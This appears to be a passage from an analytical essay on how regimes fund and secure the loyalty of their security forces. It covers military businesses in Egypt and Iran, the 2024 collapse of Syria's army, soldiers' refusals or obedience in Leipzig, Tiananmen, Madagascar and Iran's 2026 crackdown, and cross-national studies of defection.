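Modern rulers often let their forces earn money for themselves. Svolik's comparison of army-owned companies with donatives works up to a point, but a donative was a single payment, while a company goes on earning whether or not the ruler still wants it to. Companies also produce things. When army engineers build a dam, the same invoice covers the dam itself, any money that ends up in a general's pocket, and any money that buys the army's goodwill.

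In Egypt, outsiders cannot establish how large the army's businesses are. President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, a former army chief, said in 2016 that they made up 1.5 to 2 percent of the economy, but others have put the share many times higher. The generals have worked to keep their accounts private. Svolik writes that while they governed after Mubarak's fall, they proposed constitutional principles under which a council of officers alone would handle the military budget and approve any law about the armed forces. According to Sayigh's *Anatomy of a Military Fall* (2024), a 2019 constitutional amendment made the army legally independent of other state institutions, including the presidency.

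Iran's new regime set up the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps after the 1979 revolution as a force separate from the regular army. When the war with Iraq ended in 1988, President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani invited the Guards into business because he wanted their engineers for reconstruction and hoped that business would keep their commanders out of politics, as Jalilvand (2026) writes in *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state*. The Guards later profited from the patronage of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and took over projects that foreign companies had abandoned because of sanctions. Their engineering firm, Khatam al-Anbiya, has built refineries, a railway line, a dam and a gas pipeline, and it controls Tehran's international airport, according to Fortune (2026).

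Estimates of the size of this empire depend heavily on what people count. Kayhan Valadbaygi, a researcher in Amsterdam, puts the military and Iran's religious foundations together at about half of GDP by the late 2010s and well over half now (Kohlmann 2026, *Iran's economic woes expose regime's tight grip*). The foundations are not security forces, and Valadbaygi warns that shell companies and supposed charities make exact shares hard to estimate.

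The Asia Business Daily's *IRGC's Reach Extends to the Well-Known Middle Eastern Brand 'ZamZam Cola'*, citing the BBC, reports that Khatam al-Anbiya alone has more than 800 companies, 170,000 employees and revenue equal to 40 percent of GDP. Even if the revenue figure is right, it cannot mean that the firm produces 40 percent of Iran's output, because revenue includes the value of everything a company buys from its suppliers, and 170,000 people are less than 1 percent of Iran's workers. The Guards publish no financial data, as The Jerusalem Post's *IRGC business empire benefits from lifted sanctions* (2026) notes, so Jalilvand is probably wise to decline to give a percentage.

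The Guards' state funding is only a little easier to count. Daktilo1984, a Turkish outlet, estimates their official budget at $5 to 6 billion a year, including their foreign operations and the Basij militia. In *Tax Increase in Iran to Finance the IRGC and Religious Institutions*, Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to Iran's government, expects the Guards' share of oil export revenue to rise from 30 to 50 percent, worth more than $13 billion. It counts about $23 billion a year for all of Iran's forces. A good deal of this money pays for missiles and border guards, which Iran would presumably keep funding even if it didn't need to pay anyone for loyalty.

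The Guards also have powers that don't appear in any budget or list of their companies. Kohlmann describes how they blocked the stock market listing of Divar, Iran's leading classified ads site, although they owned no part of it.

By 2026 it was no longer clear whether the Iranian state was funding the Revolutionary Guards or the Guards were funding the state. The war with the United States and Israel began on February 28 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Guards helped to install his son, according to The Jerusalem Post. Sanctions and war had left the Guards collecting foreign currency that nominally belongs to the state. Jalilvand concludes that the state now relies on the Guards for revenue, rather than the Guards relying on the state.

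Little of this wealth seems to reach the ordinary police. Shortly before the unrest of January 2026, videos circulated of Iranian officers complaining about their pay, according to an Iran analyst's opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post. One officer reportedly said he was considering selling a kidney, and another described colleagues driving for ride-hailing services. Some later retracted their statements, perhaps under pressure. During the protests, members of parliament discussed a pay rise for the armed forces. An overall estimate of what Iran's security forces receive therefore combines commanders who control conglomerates with police officers who need a second job.

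### Tunisia's poor army

Tunisia's presidents, Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army weak and had little need to buy its loyalty. Svolik writes that they also barred soldiers from any political association, even the ruling party, and controlled officers' promotions themselves. The presidents relied on the police instead, so the cost of protecting the regime includes whatever the police received in pay and favours, and it may not have been low even though the army was poor.

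In early 2011, Tunisia's poor army and Egypt's much richer one both allowed their presidents to be forced from power, so an army's wealth alone did not determine whether it stood by its ruler.

### Syria's army in 2024

On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from Idlib, in north-western Syria. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on December 8. The 20,000 to 30,000 rebels faced at least 60,000 government troops, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*. Many of those troops changed into civilian clothes and went home.

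Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, earned 500,000 Syrian pounds a month, or about $40. He told Reuters in *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) that he sometimes spent all of it on food, because thieves had often taken some of the army rations before they arrived. In October 2024 Muhsen Al-Mustafa, who studies the Syrian army, gave the same figure for a lieutenant's salary in ACCORD's *Syria* (2024). New Lines Magazine puts soldiers' last salary at barely more than $20. A conscript is unlikely to have earned as much as a lieutenant, so at least one of these figures is probably inexact, but all of them are very low. Earlier in the war, soldiers earned an estimated $53 to $111 a month, according to Al Bawaba's *The pay raise for Syrian army soldiers sounds minuscule*.

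Bashar al-Assad had tried to keep soldiers' pay up, but the Syrian pound lost value faster than he could raise it. From 2018 he gave soldiers several rises that civilians did not get, as ALMustafa (2023) documents in *Salary Increases A Syrian Regime Policy Driving the Militarization of Society*. In 2011 a new state employee with a doctorate earned nearly three times as much as a newly enlisted private. By 2022 the employee earned only 1.9 percent more, and the private took home more because soldiers did not pay income tax. Assad then doubled state salaries in August 2023 and raised military pay by another 50 percent in February 2024.

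On December 4, with Aleppo lost and the rebels close to Hama, Assad decreed one more pay rise, of 50 percent, as Enab Baladi reported in *Al-Assad raises soldiers' salaries by 50%* (2024). Conscripts were excluded, according to The New Arab's *Assad raises army salaries as rebels call on Alawis to defect* (2024). The decree promised a professional soldier earning $40 a month an extra $20, but the government fell four days later. When a ruler is close to defeat, a promise of future pay is a weak incentive because soldiers may doubt he will survive to pay it.

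By then low pay had emptied many of the posts. Soldiers bribed their officers to let them off duty so that they could earn a living elsewhere. In Enab Baladi's *Army soldiers pay to evade service* (2023), a special forces reservist on about 150,000 pounds a month called this a necessity. Other officers sent men home and pocketed their salaries. Khouli's outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, one of whom his superiors did not trust with a gun. An Iraqi militia commander told Reuters of a platoon of 30 with only eight men present. The agents in Dragu and Przeworski's model only divert money, whereas Syria's officers made money by letting soldiers leave their posts.

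Soldiers on such low pay gave up little income by leaving. When Khouli's commander phoned to say a rebel convoy was coming, Khouli put his phone on airplane mode, dropped his rifle and walked away. He soon found work at a horse stable in Damascus. Even on the government's side, other employers paid better than the army. Syria Revisited's *Syrian Regime Military Contracts* lists offers from 2024 of up to 1.5 million pounds a month, one of them apparently for guarding oil trucks.

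But soldiers had been poor for years before the army collapsed, so pay can't explain the timing. In 2024 the army lost much of its foreign support. Reuters found that Iranian advisers and their militia allies had run much of its command structure. Many of the Iranians left that spring after Israeli air strikes. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that had fought for Assad, had withdrawn most of its men by October to fight Israel at home. Russian commanders left Aleppo in a hurry on the morning of the attack. The National Interest's *Why Armies Crumble* compares several recent collapses and ranks the loss of foreign patrons above corruption and poor pay.

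The army was also tired and badly led. A senior Alawite officer told New Lines Magazine that the troops around Aleppo had spent a week on alert, hungry and short of sleep. Two leading generals were rivals, and near Hama some commanders were ordered to withdraw while another was told to keep fighting. One officer said the rebels' drones "burned us down", but a lieutenant claimed his men were shooting them down with Kalashnikovs. Defeated officers and deserters have reasons to blame hunger, equipment or their superiors, and Reuters could not verify Khouli's account.

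None of this fully explains why the best-trained and most loyal units gave up Damascus without a fight. Sayigh thinks the senior command may have turned passive once it sensed that Assad could no longer bring in foreign troops or money. He also argues that Assad had broken an unspoken pact with the Alawites, who had lost tens of thousands of men defending him and then seen their living standards fall. More than 30,000 young Alawite men were evading conscription by the end, according to New Lines Magazine. By December 2024 Alawite officers had much less to protect than in 2011. The rebels were also promising not to harm Alawites, much as Severus had promised the praetorians.

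Most plausibly, years of bad pay weakened the army from within, and the loss of its allies determined when it fell. Better pay in the last week would probably have changed very little.

### Payments to everyone else

Some of what rulers spend on loyalty goes to civilians. Pertinax gave the people of Rome 100 denarii each, a thirtieth of what each praetorian got. When Julianus offered the crowd money, they shouted that they would not take it. Severus gave civilians more than Pertinax had. On the tenth anniversary of his reign, he gave ten gold pieces, worth 1,000 sesterces, to every praetorian and everyone on the public grain dole. Cassius Dio puts the total at 200 million sesterces, enough for about 200,000 people, most of whom must have been civilians.

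In Syria, Svolik notes, the Assads favoured Alawites for posts in the bureaucracy and the ruling Baath Party as well as the army. The government also gave state jobs to former soldiers and soldiers' families. An investigation cited by the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, counted about 2,800 contracts for the spouses and children of "martyrs" in 2024, and about 18,000 appointments of demobilised soldiers and security men by the end of 2021. After Assad fell, the new authorities dismissed hundreds of state employees, mainly people from these groups and former Baath Party members. A job for a soldier's widow is hard to classify, because any decent state might compensate her, but the job also gives other soldiers reason to expect that the regime will look after their families if they die for it.

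In Iran, some workers also depend on the Guards' contracts. Jalilvand expects the war to push more private companies into subcontracting for the Guards, doing much of the work while the Guards keep most of the profit. If the Guards lost their contracts, many of the subcontractors' workers could lose their jobs, at least until someone else took over the projects.

The public also pays for this, sometimes directly. Al-Mustafa found that Syrian governments usually raised the prices of subsidised goods around the time they raised state salaries. Assad lifted fuel subsidies when he doubled those salaries in August 2023, according to Arab News' *Syria doubles pay for civil servants, military personnel* (2023). His government also sold exemptions from military service to Syrians abroad for up to $10,000 each. Al-Mustafa calculated that one such fee covered a month's salary for 280 officers.

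## When troops were ordered against crowds: 1989, 2011 and 2025-26

Syria's conscripts dropped their rifles in 2024 as an armed enemy advanced on them. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd is in much less danger, so fear of dying that day explains less of what he does. He may not want to shoot these particular people, worry about what will happen to him if they win, or doubt that other soldiers will fire.

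### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig, in communist East Germany, marched on Monday evenings after prayers for peace. On October 8, the day before one of these marches, the party leader Erich Honecker telegraphed his district secretaries to stop any further "riots" from the outset. Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (roughly, "police methods can no longer deal with this") describes the Leipzig police's plan for carrying out the order. About 8,000 men were available from the police, interior ministry reserves, combat units of the secret police, factory militias and the army. Another 5,000 party members and officials were assigned to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the police would split it, surround the pieces and arrest the ringleaders. They had practised this the day before.

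Nobody has established whether they also had orders to shoot. Schneider writes in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* that it is still unclear whether there was a special order for that day, but that Honecker's secret order of September 26, which told the forces to prevent riots from the start, still applied. Officials openly threatened to use weapons. According to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, people in the city thought "a violent response on the Chinese model" was possible.

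More than 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, almost nine for every man on the government's side. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched live video without sound, and their chief of staff saw no way to push so many people off the ring road. At 6:35 p.m. the city's police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's approval to protect his own men instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting party secretary, then told the forces to act only if someone attacked them or state property, which no one did.

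Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. According to the Runde Ecke museum's page *October 9, 1989*, Hackenberg revoked the order on his own because he could not reach Honecker by phone. Supporters of Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, credited his personal intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). By Hertle's timing, Krenz returned Hackenberg's call only after the march had passed the railway station where the police were supposed to stop it, which suggests he acted too late to prevent violence. In the museum's version a local official disobeyed Berlin, but in Hertle's nobody refused an order, because the man on the scene asked permission to back down and a minister gave it.

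The factory militias came closer to refusing, and did so before the march began. Of the units called out, only one battalion appeared at full strength, and five companies had between 40 and 58 percent of their men. Hertle writes that half the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides. The militiamen were part-time fighters who worked in local factories, and many presumably knew people who were marching.

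That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur had also met three local party officials, a churchman and a writer at his home. They drafted an appeal for calm and dialogue, which went out on local radio. A policeman who heard it would have learned that some party officials wanted no bloodshed, and he might have wondered who would support him if he fired.

China's leaders had faced a similar decision that May, when students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. They chose to send the army, but Xu Qinxian, one of their best generals, refused to lead his men in. A six-hour video of his secret 1990 court-martial appeared online on November 25, 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that two historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt that the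 video is genuine.

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from Beijing. The English transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), shows how he received the order. On May 18, 1989, he left hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone, and went to the headquarters of the Beijing military region. The region's political commissar and deputy commander passed on an order from the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the army, to bring 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to the capital by May 20. When he asked what the "other weapons" on the list were, they told him they were heavy machine guns.

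Xu replied that the protests were a mass political movement and that the leadership should deal with them mainly by political means. If the leadership needed force, the police and armed police should be enough. If it had to use the army, it should keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. He told the court that the lines are clear in a battle, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He also told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

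He refused less than his later fame suggests. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar and added that he would not command the operation himself. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he, as an individual, was unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing troops or inciting them to rebel. He had good reason to play down his disobedience at trial, but the prosecution also accepted that he had made the call. It objected that he had done so only under duress, and that a commander who refuses to command is insubordinate anyway.

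The leadership dismissed Xu and secretly sentenced him, according to NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders*. His army went to Beijing without him. On the night of June 3 it was among the units that shot their way towards the square, and the troops killed hundreds of people at least. Leaflets in the square had called Xu a hero of democracy, so word of his refusal had spread, but too few officers followed him to stop the operation.

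Xu's superiors had sixteen days to replace him and needed only one other officer willing to take his place. In Leipzig the police had only minutes, because a crowd far larger than the plan allowed for was already moving. Half the militia was missing, and replacing Straßenburg at 6:35 would have achieved nothing by 6:45. The leaders also differed in their will to proceed. After Xu objected, colleagues visited him in hospital to change his mind, while Straßenburg's minister agreed to his request to back off.

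Romania's army fired on protesters and then joined them within a week. From December 17, 1989, troops fired on crowds in Timișoara on the orders of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. On December 22, after the defence minister's sudden death, the army in Bucharest went over to the protesters and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. Soldiers shot him and his wife on Christmas Day after a brief trial. Soldiers who had fired on crowds were able to abandon Ceaușescu even though they shared his guilt, and it helped that they could afterwards blame the dead couple. The killing continued after the army changed sides, and most of the revolution's victims died in the confused fighting that followed his flight.

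### The Arab uprisings of 2011

Tunisia is the most often cited case of an army refusing orders in 2011, and also the least certain. By Svolik's account, the army chief, General Rachid Ammar, defied President Ben Ali's order to help the police. In a more extreme version that circulated widely, Ben Ali ordered Ammar to fire on the crowds. Whether he gave either order remains in dispute. The army did not save Ben Ali, and he fled in January 2011.

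The dispute over whether Ammar refused an order to fire affects what the case shows. If he did, Tunisia is an example of a general checking a ruler at the decisive moment. If nobody asked him to fire, the army still constrained Ben Ali, but earlier and less visibly. Ben Ali may have left because he did not expect an army he had kept at a distance to shoot for him. When a ruler withholds an order because he expects soldiers to refuse it, there is no open refusal to record.

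Egypt's army had far more to lose than Tunisia's. It had been the regime's main support since officers overthrew the monarchy in 1952, and an emergency law, in force since 1967 with only short breaks, had given it a formal role in repression. Svolik describes its choice in 2011 as a calculated risk. If the generals backed President Hosni Mubarak and won, they would keep or increase their privileges, but if they lost, they could be left with nothing. If they sided with the crowd, they would keep their privileges for a while and might lose them slowly under democracy.

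Egypt's officers let Mubarak fall. Svolik thinks they then hoped for a bargain with Egypt's liberals, in which the officers would protect the liberals' vision of democracy against the poor and the conservative majority and keep their own privileges in return. None of this required the officers to like the protesters, and in 2013 they took power themselves.

Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, had put family members and tribal relatives in the most sensitive security posts. Parts of the army in the east joined the uprising early on, while the forces closest to the family fought for months. In Syria, defections never broke the core of the army, whose Alawite officers expected to share the Asads' fate. Both rulers had enough loyal troops to start a civil war but too few to end the uprising quickly. Foreign air forces bombed Qaddafi's troops, and he lasted until autumn 2011. Bashar al-Asad, who had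 foreign allies, lasted until 2024.

A partial refusal was in some ways the worst outcome for the public. When an army split, as Yemen's did in 2011, both sides had weapons and something to fight over. In Tunisia, where the army as a whole stayed out, the ruler left within weeks.

Svolik credits 1,200 Saudi troops with saving Bahrain's "crumbling monarchy". Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, like Saudi Arabia's, and most of its subjects are Shia. The Saudi soldiers had no relatives among the protesters and would go home whatever happened to the country. But there were few of them, and Bahrain's own forces did not desert the king either. The Saudis' arrival may have mattered more as a signal to Bahraini policemen and protesters that a much larger neighbour would not let the monarchy fall, which made an uprising look less worth joining.

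### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests over power and water shortages began in Madagascar on September 25, 2025, led by a youth movement that called itself Gen Z. The United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first days. President Andry Rajoelina admitted to 12 and claimed all of them were looters and vandals. He dismissed his government and made an army general prime minister, but the protests continued.

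On October 11 officers of CAPSAT, a unit that handles the army's personnel, administration and technical services, released a video from their camp outside the capital, Antananarivo. AFP's *Madagascar soldiers join protesters as thousands gather in Antananarivo* (2025) reports that Colonel Michael Randrianirina called on soldiers, gendarmes and police to "refuse to be paid to shoot our friends, our brothers and our sisters". His soldiers then drove into the city to join the crowd. Some of the police who had been firing tear gas and stun grenades left, and the protesters could reach the square in front of the city hall, which the police had kept them out of.

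Some on the government's side resisted violently. Randrianirina told AFP that forces at a barracks had fired on his men as they passed, killing a soldier and wounding a journalist. Local media reported two dead and 26 injured that day. AFP could not tell how many soldiers had answered the colonel's call.

As far as the public record shows, nobody had ordered CAPSAT itself to shoot. Its officers kept the army's personnel files and ran its logistics, and it was not a riot or combat unit. They soon declared that all orders to the armed forces would now come from their headquarters. A new army chief of staff took over with their backing and the armed forces minister's approval, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). The opposition leader said Rajoelina left the country on October 12. A military source told Reuters that he flew out on a French military aircraft.

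Rajoelina had anticipated this danger. Soldiers from the same camp had mutinied in 2009, during the uprising that brought him to power. The risk analyst Rose Mumanya told DW that he had since tried to place loyalists in other units, but that CAPSAT had stayed independent of him. She also said its leaders were close to business elites who had grown suspicious of Rajoelina over several years, so the unit probably had motives beyond pity for the demonstrators.

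On October 14, just after the National Assembly had impeached Rajoelina for fleeing, Randrianirina announced that his unit had taken power and suspended the constitution. He became interim president three days later. International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) describes a largely civilian cabinet working alongside a military-led committee for up to two years, followed by elections. On the night the soldiers arrived, no more than three days before the takeover, the Gen Z movement had thanked them for a "powerful and historic gesture" and said in the same statement that it wanted no coup d'état.

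### Iran, January 2026

Iran's protests began on December 28, 2025, over the collapsing economy, and soon turned against the whole political system. On January 3, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that rioters should "be put in their place". On the evening of January 8, with huge crowds in the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

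The shooting was heaviest on January 8 and 9. Some of it came before the reported order, so commanders either had earlier instructions or acted without any. Iran International, an opposition news outlet based in London, found similar tactics in several cities of Tehran province, so the capital may have coordinated them to some extent.

The riot police, the Revolutionary Guards, the Guards' volunteer militia (the Basij) and plainclothes agents all deployed at the same time. The riot police commander said his men had used water cannon, paintball guns and stun devices, but no firearms. Witnesses told the UN mission that they saw security forces firing rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns into crowds.

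Iran's regular army stayed mostly in the background. Ynet's *Cracks behind the uniforms* reports that it guarded government buildings and other sites, which freed the Guards for the streets. That suited the government, because the army has many conscripts. Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026) explains that Iran recruits the Basij partly through the personal networks of intelligence officials, then trains and vets them for loyalty. In the army, many conscripts do non-combat work, and religious minorities cannot hold leadership posts. OSW's *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* notes that Iran also reportedly brought in up to 5,000 Shia militiamen from Iraq.

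Accounts differ on how hard-pressed the government was. OSW, a Polish research institute, took the use of ordinary Guards units and foreign militiamen as a sign of how serious the threat was. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* found little evidence that the authorities had needed to rely heavily on elite Guards units. Such reliance might have signalled that other forces were refusing orders. Ynet's report said elite units were mainly responsible in the worst moments. All three accounts date from the first weeks, when the country was still largely cut off, and they agree that no senior commander is known to have changed sides.

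People in the security forces did have doubts. Roxana Saberi, an American journalist, exchanged handwritten messages through a go-between with a riot police officer, a Sunni Kurd from western Iran, and published them in August as *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (Saberi 2026). On January 7, the day before the worst killing began, he wrote that everyone at his station thought the regime was collapsing. His commanders were almost all Shia and told men like him little. His family wanted him to take off his uniform. He wrote that he had joined for the income and had never been able to kill even a sheep. But he expected an order to shoot if the leaders felt in real danger, and wrote that if he disobeyed, "they'll kill me."

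The authorities encouraged that belief. After January 8 the Guards' intelligence organization publicly warned against "insubordination, desertion or disobedience" and threatened prosecutions. Ynet also mentions unconfirmed reports that confidential directives sent anyone who refused to special military courts. A rights group told Fox News that a court had sentenced a young soldier, Javid Khales, to death for refusing to fire. No details of his case were available, so it is uncertain what he did or what happened to him.

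In another known case, Shahrzad Zamiri, a colonel in the cyber police, went to the protests, allegedly helped demonstrators, and was still in prison awaiting trial in August 2026, according to Iran International's *Female Iranian colonel charged after allegedly aiding protesters* (2026). A Guards member told Ynet's reporter through a go-between that he had stopped going to work, citing severe depression. Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, had claimed that 50,000 soldiers and security men had pledged loyalty to him. If they existed, no one noticed them act on January 8 and 9.

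The number of dead is still uncertain. On September 21, Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN fact-finding mission, said that Iran had published the names of 3,038 dead, but that the mission thought the real number might be significantly higher and was still investigating (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Estimates from earlier in the year vary by a factor of about ten.

| Date of figure | Whose figure | Deaths |
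|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Estimates quoted by RUSI | More than 2,500; one report of 16,500 feared dead |
| January 18 | HRANA, a rights group in the US, cited by OSW | 3,919 confirmed; 8,949 more under verification |
| January 21 | Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, cited by the UN Human Rights Council | 3,117, including security forces |
| About the end of January | Some rights organizations, cited by Ynet | More than 30,000 in two days |
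| March | A rights group the UN mission considers credible, cited by the UN Human Rights Council | Over 7,000, including at least 200 from the security forces |
| September 21 | Iran's published list of names, cited by UN Geneva | 3,038 |

OSW's "moderate" figure of about 13,000 protesters is close to the sum of HRANA's confirmed and unconfirmed deaths, so OSW seems to have assumed that nearly every unconfirmed report was true. The March figure of over 7,000 is based on more checking. The estimate of 30,000 would need much better evidence than anyone has published. Even the government's count is about three times the estimated toll of the 2019-20 protests, the deadliest until then.

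In September the UN mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). By then the government had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests and survived a war that killed Khamenei. Ynet had reported that either foreign intervention or Khamenei's death might quickly break the forces' cohesion. The riot police officer told Saberi in April that colleagues had died in the bombing, that commanders kept moving house, and that everyone was angry and afraid. But the men went on serving, and in August Iran International still knew of only isolated dissent among those who had put down the protests.

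### Why some forces held

Sympathy for the crowd was present almost everywhere, so it cannot explain the difference between Leipzig and Tehran. Xu worried about killing bystanders, Randrianirina spoke of brothers and sisters, and the Kurdish officer's family opposed the regime he served. But the danger of acting on that sympathy varied. A militiaman in Leipzig could stay at home along with half his unit, while the Kurdish officer expected to die if he disobeyed.

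Punishment works much better on one man than on a unit that moves together. Iran could arrest a colonel who went to a demonstration alone, but Rajoelina could hardly arrest CAPSAT, which left camp armed and under its own commander. Xu had the rank to bring a whole army with him, but he withdrew only himself and told the army's commissar to work out the rest. Rulers can survive that kind of refusal, as China's leaders did.

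Rival forces helped rulers only where those forces were willing to fight. Madagascar's police and gendarmes were still on the president's side on the morning of October 11, and someone at a barracks shot at the mutineers, but other units soon dispersed. Ben Ali's police fought for him until the crowds overwhelmed them, and he had no second force he could trust. Iran's government had several forces on the streets at once, with different recruits and commanders. If a police company had held back, a Basij unit might have been nearby. Estimates put the Guards at around 290,000 members and the active Basij at up to 700,000, so the regime could also lose many wavering members with little effect.

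Sect explains a lot about how Syria's officers behaved and something about Bahrain, but soldiers can fire on a crowd without a sectarian divide. Chinese soldiers fired on people of their own nationality and, for the most part, with the same upbringing. A difference of sect between commanders and their men doesn't always break a force either. Sunni officers in western Iran were less of a problem for their Shia superiors than that difference would suggest. The effect of ideology is harder to judge from outside. The Guards held sessions in which clerics called the protesters enemies of God, and officials described them as foreign agents. This may have convinced some men, while others may just have found it easier to shoot once they had been given a reason.

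Foreign troops can decide the outcome whether they intervene or not. In 2011 Bahrain's police could count on support from Saudi troops. In 1989 several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany, but they stayed in their barracks, so Honecker's men in Leipzig could not count on anyone to rescue them if a massacre set off a wider uprising.

That leaves beliefs about who would win, which are decisive in the models of reluctant agents. Leipzig fits those models because every policeman on the ring road could see how many people were coming and how few militiamen had turned up. Madagascar fits too, because CAPSAT announced its refusal on video, and any gendarme with a phone could work out that he might soon be on the losing side.

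Iran fits the theory less well. Everyone at the officer's station believed the regime was finished, yet no revolt followed. One explanation is that the regime's future mattered less to him than what would happen that night, when the men next to him might fire and his commander was watching. The blackout probably also helped prevent a revolt. RUSI points out that it gave the government cover for the crackdown. It would also have kept hesitant units from learning of others in different cities, and a policeman in Mashhad had no way to see a video like Randrianirina's. This is a guess, since most of these men have not been able to speak, and fear of execution alone may explain why they did not revolt.

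Massacres can also wear an army down slowly. A military analyst in Tehran told Ynet's reporter that the shah's forces had effectively collapsed in the last two months of his rule, partly because of the shooting of protesters on September 8, 1978. If a similar delay applies to the Islamic Republic, its forces' loyalty in January 2026 was weaker evidence of lasting loyalty than it appeared at the time. However, the Islamic Republic has more layers of security forces than the shah had, and they had not collapsed by September 2026.

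A handful of cases cannot settle how much each factor matters. China in 1989 and Iran in 2026 both combined determined leaders, replaceable officers, harsh punishments and some belief in the cause, and none of the regimes covered here had all of these except the harsh punishments. Famous cases also overstate how often troops and police refuse orders, because a general's refusal attracts far more attention than a police company dispersing a march as ordered. But some refusals are concealed. China kept Xu's trial hidden for thirty-five years, and Iran rarely lets such cases become public.

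People are also more willing to march when they think soldiers will not shoot, and rulers are more willing to call soldiers out when they think the soldiers will. Confrontations therefore often happen when one side has misjudged the other. In Leipzig, the planners underestimated the crowd, having expected up to 50,000 marchers. In Iran, the protesters probably underestimated the force they would face, because they had grown used to birdshot and tear gas, and this time the security forces used machine guns.

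## How often forces refuse: cross-national data and surveys of soldiers

*Divided loyalty* (Johnson and Margulies, 2025) found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence against protesters, although activists and scholars often assume that conscripts will not shoot at people like themselves. The study covered more than 36,000 protest-day events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, and recorded whether soldiers responded to each event and how. It also found no evidence that conscription deterred governments from sending soldiers against protesters. Governments with conscript armies sent soldiers more often.

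They also looked at the share of a country's population that serves in its military, since a larger share should mean closer ties between soldiers and protesters. They found weak evidence that a larger share goes with less violence. Margulies and a co-author, writing in Good Authority, attribute this to unusual violence by small, exclusive armies rather than restraint by larger ones.

Soldiers responded to only a small portion of the protests. Once a government had deployed them, though, the probability that they would use violence was "quite high", whether they were conscripts or volunteers. This doesn't mean soldiers obey nearly every order to shoot, because rulers may deploy only the armies they expect to obey. Suppose a hundred rulers face large protests, half of them have armies that would refuse, and every ruler knows which kind he has. Only the fifty with obedient armies send soldiers,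 so a researcher would see soldiers obeying every time. Margulies and his co-author suggest another explanation for the high probability of violence, that governments willing to use soldiers at home may be more willing to use violence. Both explanations could be true.

Conscription also affects who turns up to protest. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (Cebul and Grewal, 2022) reports an experiment during Algeria's 2019 uprising in which some Algerians were reminded that their army consisted largely of conscripts. Those people expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. If the same thing happens elsewhere, conscript armies may face bolder crowds than volunteer armies, which could hide some of the conscripts' reluctance to shoot. Alternatively, protesters may be risking their lives on a mostly mistaken belief that conscripts are less likely to repress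 them.

### Defections and successful campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 whole campaigns between 1900 and 2006, because a single day's protest rarely decides whether a ruler survives. Most of the campaigns aimed to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The researchers also recorded whether the security forces defected, by which they meant a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders. This includes refusing to shoot as well as changing sides, but not a few soldiers slipping away.

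Their most striking result is that nonviolent campaigns had 46 times the odds of success when the security forces defected. Odds here are the number of successes for every failure. Suppose that, leaving partial successes aside, campaigns without defections succeed once for every four failures, or 20 percent of the time. Campaigns with defections would then succeed 46 times for every four failures, or 92 percent of the time. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the exact figure deserves little weight. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) cites a later book by the same two researchers for a much smaller effect, with major defections making an uprising 60 percent more likely to succeed.

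Security forces defected in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half of those successes happened without defections. In violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference to the outcome.

Some soldiers defect because they expect the regime to fall, so defections that precede a regime's fall did not necessarily cause it. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, builds a theory on this, in which security forces judge who is likely to win and join that side. If soldiers changed sides only in the last week, when everyone knew the campaign had won, defections would predict success almost perfectly without having caused any of it. Stephan and Chenoweth's data cannot rule this out, because they have one entry per campaign, for the year in which it peaked, and a defection on the last day counts as much as one in the first week. Stephan and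 Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes.

Causation can also run in both directions within a few hours. The police officers who left after CAPSAT's announcement in Madagascar may have expected the president to fall, and by leaving they made his fall more likely. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know when each unit left and what its members had expected the day before.

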